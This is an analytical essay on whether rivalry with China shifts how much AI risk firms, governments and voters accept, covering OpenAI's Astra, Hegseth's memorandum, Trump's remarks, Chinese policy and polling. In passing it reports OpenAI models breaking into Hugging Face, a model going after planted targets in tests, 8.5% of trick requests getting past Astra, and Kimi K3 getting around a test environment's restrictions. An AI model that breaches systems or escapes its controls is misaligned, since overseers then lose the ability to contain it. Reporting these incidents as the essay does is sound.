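The best evidence that companies will give up speed for safety comes from OpenAI's handling of Astra. The company wrote that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Monitoring alone added roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). It confirmed on 1 September that Astra had reached the Critical level and released the model two days later, less than four weeks after the first warning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls Astra the most capable model the company had ever broadly deployed.

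The time does seem to have improved safety somewhat. OpenAI simulated the test that had led to the break-in and planted tempting targets around it. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went after those targets in 56% of trials, while Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into helping with forbidden hacking, compared with 59% for Sol. The remaining 8.5% got past Astra, though OpenAI had other defences behind it. OpenAI ran these tests on its own product, and a model may behave better in a test than in real use.

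It is less clear that OpenAI kept its written promise. In 2025 it said that if a model reached the Critical level for hacking, it would "halt further development" until it had specified good enough safeguards. In August it paused only the work on Astra that did not yet meet its new controls, and continued the rest. Whether this kept the promise depends on whether the new controls were the safeguards it still had to specify. OpenAI had also expected to update its framework before any model reached the Critical level, but it was still rewriting the framework after it had warned about Astra.

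Governments caused some of the delays that year. Nolan reports that American officials made OpenAI postpone the full release of GPT-5.6, and that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls. New laws also require companies to explain their safety practices. In 2026 OpenAI published a separate governance framework to show how its practices fitted the rules in California and the European Union. A company that holds back a model or publishes a stricter policy may therefore be complying with a government rather than changing its own view of the risk.

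A company that keeps a model off the market while competitors sell theirs gives up revenue, but it can still use the model to do research and stay ahead. Keeping a model inside the company does not prevent every accident. One of the two models that broke into Hugging Face was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. According to Nolan, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the prototype after the break-in.

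## Governments and the public: does the China argument change tolerance of AI risk?

In 2026 American officials held up some AI companies' releases while ordering their own armed forces to adopt new models faster. In January the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, issued an AI strategy in a memorandum from its secretary, Pete Hegseth. Few officials have said as openly as Hegseth that a race justifies a risk. He told commanders that the dangers of going too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

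### What Hegseth ordered

AI researchers use "alignment" to mean getting a system to pursue the goals its makers intend. Hegseth didn't define the word. Elsewhere in the memorandum he uses "aligned" in the ordinary sense, to describe policies that agree with the President's plans. The sentence appears under the heading "Speed Wins", among remarks about cycle times and adoption rates, so he may have meant only that staff should not wait until everyone agrees. *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research group, takes the word in its technical sense. That reading is probably right, since the subject was AI, but the text is ambiguous.

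The rest of the memorandum makes the ambiguity less important. Hegseth listed "test and evaluation and certification" among the areas where officials must remove obstacles, and told them to approach risk trade-offs "as if we were at war". He set up a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not written into law. He wanted the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release. He required his flagship projects to report their speed every month, but did not ask them to count errors or accidents.

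Hegseth's phrase "as if" implies that the country was not at war. In 1947 the panel that reviewed the Hanford plutonium works concluded that wartime risks were no longer appropriate in peacetime, whereas Hegseth was asking people to accept wartime risks in peacetime. He gave no date or condition for ending the wartime standard, because he expected the race to last "for the foreseeable future". He also never named China and wrote only of "adversaries", over whom he said the United States already had a lead.

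Hegseth's sentence gives an answer to the threshold formula without the numbers needed to work it out. It covers every use of AI in a department of three million people, from office work to what he called "kill chain execution", the steps from finding a target to attacking it. Speed may easily be worth the risk that a chatbot garbles a travel form, since somebody can fill it in again, but if a system picks the wrong target, people die. The same judgement could be right for both uses only if delay did great harm in both. In his defence, a memorandum to a whole department can only set a direction, and his board cannot waive the laws that govern weapons.

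CNAS calls the strategy's urgency "appropriate" but argues that alignment will matter more as models improve. A system that has learned the wrong goal will pursue it more effectively as it becomes more capable. It may also pass its tests, because the wrong goal and the right one can lead to the same behaviour until conditions change, as they constantly do in war. Older software has already failed in wartime. In 2003 American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British aircraft and an American one, killing three airmen. If the CNAS paper is right, haste can reduce the chance of winning as well as raise the chance of an accident. LeMay believed roughly the same about bombers that crashed in training.

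The Navy later included the same trade-off in its own strategy, according to The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*. By June 2026, about 1.5 million people a day were using the department's main AI platform, up from 80,000 at its launch six months earlier. The military also reportedly used Anthropic's Claude for target analysis and strike planning in the war against Iran. The orders therefore had practical effects, but the growth in use does not show whether errors also increased.

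Hegseth also wanted models free from company rules that limit lawful military uses. The administration shut Anthropic out of government systems after the company insisted on restrictions on fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Much of that dispute was about deliberate use rather than accident risk. But CNAS attributes it partly to a disagreement over how reliable the models were, and the government was willing to accept more risk from unreliability than Anthropic was.

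Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West, of the AI Now Institute, had warned of something like this in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025). They point out that engineers judge nuclear plants and other dangerous systems against agreed limits on risk, many of which date from the Cold War, but that nobody has agreed such limits for AI. They argue that AI companies and some AI safety organisations have instead set their own tolerances, skewed by talk of an arms race, and loosened the definitions of established safety terms. They expect this to weaken American security, because the armed forces will depend on systems that would have failed the older standards.

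Hegseth's treatment of testing as an obstacle fits Khlaaf and West's argument well, but the history they give complicates it. If the strict limits for nuclear systems came out of the Cold War, fear of an adversary does not always loosen standards. Their argument is also about who sets the limits, and they do not measure how much any official's tolerance has changed.

### From licences to "whoever wins"

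American leaders talked about AI risk quite differently in 2023. That May, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and OpenAI's Sam Altman asked the Senate to require licenses for the most powerful models. In October, President Biden ordered their developers to share safety test results with the government. In 2025, Altman told senators at a hearing on the AI race that requiring companies to get approval before releasing models would be disastrous for American leadership.

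By then Trump had revoked Biden's order, on the first day of his second term in January 2025. Three days later he made it national policy to "sustain and enhance" American dominance in AI. In February Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety".

The change of government explains the change of policy better than any change in the threat from China does. Biden's officials feared China too, and had restricted its access to advanced chips a year before they wrote their safety rules. The Republican Party promised to repeal those rules in its 2024 platform, which complained that they hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas. DeepSeek's R1, the model that convinced many Americans that China was catching up, came out on the day Trump took office and caused alarm in Washington only the following week. The threat from China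 then became a reason to continue the new policy.

In September 2026 the companies asked for a slowdown and the President refused. Amodei published his proposal on 12 September, and Altman and Elon Musk soon agreed. The next day reporters asked Trump about it at his golf resort in Ireland. He said that the United States was leading China and that "whoever wins with AI wins" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). He said guardrails were possible but called people who raised the dangers "negative forces" who talked about "things that won't happen". Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, also accepted a need for guardrails that day but warned that losing the lead to China would threaten national security.

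Two weeks later, just after a three-day summit with Xi Jinping, Trump went further, saying the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes" and comparing fears about AI to other supposed hoaxes, including global warming. *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026), an Al Jazeera report, also quotes him on working with China: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

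Hegseth and Trump both rejected caution, but Hegseth acknowledged a risk and accepted it, while Trump mostly denied that there was one. Trump's statements are therefore weak evidence that fear of China made him tolerate more risk. He may have believed the danger was tiny for reasons unrelated to China, or the wish to stay ahead may have made the warnings easier to dismiss. His remarks suggest the second explanation at least in part, since he said that critics wanted to "stop our progress, because we're leading China by a lot".

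That boast is hard to reconcile with the race models, in which a country far ahead could give up some of its lead to take precautions and still finish first. Trump treated the lead as if none of it could be given up. He could defend this by arguing that leads in AI disappear quickly, but then it would be odd to call this one large.

His tone softened in November. Early that month he said he did not mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the country far behind China. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's bad elements needed careful management but that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation". He met Xi that day at a summit in Shenzhen, and the next day he announced that they had agreed on "some joint guardrails". jacquesthibs (2026) reports in *Trump on superintelligence* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had also agreed to keep humans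 involved in military decisions. China's record of the meeting is short and adds little.

The three November statements are more consistent than they sound. A rule that binds only American companies might reduce the United States' lead, but one that binds both countries would not necessarily do so, as with the 1963 test ban with the Soviet Union. Each side could check that the other was complying with that ban, but nobody has published the terms of the joint guardrails, so it is unclear whether they would allow similar checks.

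Nobody seems to have measured how often officials invoke China when they discuss AI safety, or whether they do so more than in 2023. Without a count, a writer's choice of quotations can make the trend look steep or flat. The quotations here lean towards presidents and chief executives, who speak to make an impression.

### How Beijing read the slowdown

On 9 September, China's commerce ministry accused the United States of pursuing "technological hegemony". According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), the ministry was responding to American accusations that Chinese companies were copying the abilities of American models by training on their output, a method known as distillation. The ministry also threatened countermeasures and said it was willing to hold talks on AI. Some reports confused this dispute with Chinese officials' separate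 objections to Amodei's essay, which appeared three days later. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026), for example, says the ministry called the essay further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony".

Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun responded to Amodei on 14 September, saying that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the governance of AI, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). The state-run newspaper Global Times more bluntly called the essay a "Cold War playbook".

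The paper had an obvious interest in saying so, but Amodei had in fact asked Washington to keep advanced chips from China and to preserve the American lead during any slowdown. Lizzi Lee, of the Asia Society Policy Institute, asked what cooperation on safety could look like if the United States was also restricting China's computing power. Krasodomski (2026), writing from London in *Is AI really getting out of control?*, took the warning seriously but did not want it used as a pretext for escalating the rivalry.

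Xin Qiang, a Chinese scholar at Fudan University, made much the same argument about Washington that Khlaaf and West had made about the AI companies. He said that containing China was taking up American attention while safety was "in danger of being pushed aside". *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026) reported his remarks in the Global Times, which does not look for similar faults in the Chinese government.

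### Loss of control in Chinese policy

The Straits Times (2026), in *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, shows that China's official texts have paid more attention to the danger even as the rivalry has got worse. In September 2024 a safety framework prepared under China's internet regulator said that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. A year later the regulator added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and made "preventing loss of control" a governing principle. In May 2026 it issued guidelines for AI agents, which require developers to get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour and leave final decisions to the user. Xi said in July that AI should always remain under human control.

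On 16 November, the Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, published Qing Yuan's (青原, 2026) *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to Meet the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance"). Qing warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraint, and that during an intelligence explosion AI might develop goals people did not expect and even threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

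The same texts also express rivalry. Qing Yuan blames "certain countries" for repeated export controls and exclusive clubs, and says the resulting distrust has delayed work on military AI and joint risk assessment. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who Takes the Blame if AI Gets Out of Control?") (Zhong Yan [钟言], 2026) presented the break-in as proof that the United States pays too little attention to safety. The Minister of State Security, Chen Yixin, wrote in September that advanced American models could endanger China's critical infrastructure, and called for much stronger AI security.

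American progress in AI gave Chinese officials a reason to talk about safety, both as a defence against American models and as a way to look more responsible than Washington. Much of this is protection against other countries' AI. A government can strengthen its power grid against American hacking tools without making its own companies more careful. In August a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, got around the restrictions of a British government test environment, so American models are not the only danger.

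None of these writers asks China to slow down. Zhong Yan rules out refusing to develop or use AI and criticises the European Union for regulating so strictly that it discourages innovation. Qiushi's online follow-up, *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026) ("Working Together for a Fair and Reasonable System of Global AI Governance"), recommends that countries begin with non-sensitive topics, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. This is a sensible way to build trust, but it delays joint work on runaway AI, the gravest danger in the November essay, until the easy projects have succeeded.

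Chinese AI companies seem less worried than the journal. According to jacquesthibs, Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called self-improving AI "a very plain idea".

A law would be better evidence of the AI risk China accepts than an essay is. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) ("China to Accelerate Work on Comprehensive AI Legislation") reports that China's planning agency said on 3 November that it would speed up work on a comprehensive AI law, but that the country still has no single national statute on AI. If the law forced Chinese developers to hold back dangerous models while American companies released theirs, it would be strong evidence that rivalry had not raised the risk China accepts. So far the evidence is mostly public statements, but these do count against the claim that a country in a race has to stop talking about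 loss of control. In 2026 Xi was warning about the danger while Trump was calling it a hoax, though each country had faced the other as a rival throughout.

### Asking voters about a race

American officials who invoke China are partly speaking to voters, who are easier to study in experiments than presidents. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe ran an early experiment on voters in June 2018 and published it in *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019). They surveyed 2,000 American adults and told those in the experiment that analysts believed an AI arms race with China was beginning. Some participants read nothing more, while others read a short news article that either urged the country to stay ahead, warned that the race could lead to a catastrophic war, or combined that warning with an appeal to common humanity.

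Everyone then rated two policies, each presented with a drawback. The first was to invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if that made the arms race worse. The second was to work hard to cooperate with China, even if that meant giving up some American advantages.

Respondents leaned mildly towards both cooperation and investment. Zhang and Dafoe wrote the two statements as rival policies, but many respondents evidently saw no conflict between them. Only the group that had read the plain warning about war agreed significantly more with cooperation than with investment. Those who had read the article about staying ahead did not significantly favour investment over cooperation.

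The experiment is modest evidence that a message about danger can move opinion at least as well as one about winning. It is weaker evidence about accident risk, because the warning was about war, a different danger of a race, and nobody had to choose how likely an accident could be before the country should stop. Even the people who read no article had heard that a race with China was under way, so the experiment cannot show what would have happened without a rival. It is also old enough that most participants had never used a chatbot that could hold a conversation.

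Pollsters often ask about the trade-off more directly. In the spring of 2025 Gallup asked Americans whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. About 80% chose the rules and 9% chose speed. But data security is popular in its own right and may have attracted some people who seldom think about accidents. The question also gave no reason to want speed, and someone who feared China might have answered differently if the second option had mentioned falling behind.

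Even a poll that mentioned China could not measure the effect of mentioning it. Suppose 80% of people preferred safety rules when the question left China out, and 65% did when it warned that China might take the lead. A pollster who used only the second wording would correctly report that most people put safety first despite the threat, but would miss that the warning had lowered support by 15 percentage points. To measure that effect, researchers have to randomly assign people to one of the two wordings. A third version, about falling behind another American company, would show whether an adversary matters more than a commercial competitor.

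Survey respondents also face no consequences for their answers. Health workers who were offered the smallpox vaccine could refuse it and avoid the risk, but voters cannot opt out of exposure to a runaway AI system, so polls may be the only measure of the risk they would accept.

### Why officials and voters may weigh it differently

Officials and voters may put different values into the same formula. A defence secretary whose forces fall behind has failed at his main job and will be blamed for it. The harm from an accident may fall mostly on other people, perhaps years later and under another secretary. Relative to an accident, a Chinese lead is therefore a larger loss for him than for a voter who could lose their job or life because of AI and would gain little from an American victory.

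Officials also see secret intelligence about China that voters don't, and it might justify more fear than the public feels. It might also mislead officials, as estimates of Soviet missiles did in the 1950s, and voters cannot tell which. Voters who distrust the government, or the companies that stand to gain, will discount warnings about China, fairly or not.

The gap between governments and the public may be narrower than it looks in a single poll. Most people want their country to be both ahead and safe, and when a survey lets them choose both, as Zhang and Dafoe's did, they do. Officials more often have to choose between the two. Some people who prefer safety rules in the abstract might agree to drop a particular rule if a president told them, during a crisis with China, that the country was about to lose its lead because of it.

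Officials can also ignore a majority that does not vote on the issue. Someone may tell a pollster that AI needs strict rules and then choose a candidate because of prices or immigration, while an AI company cares about the rules every day. The China argument may therefore succeed without changing most voters' minds, if it persuades a few dozen legislators. It did not persuade enough of them in 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop the proposed ban on state AI laws.
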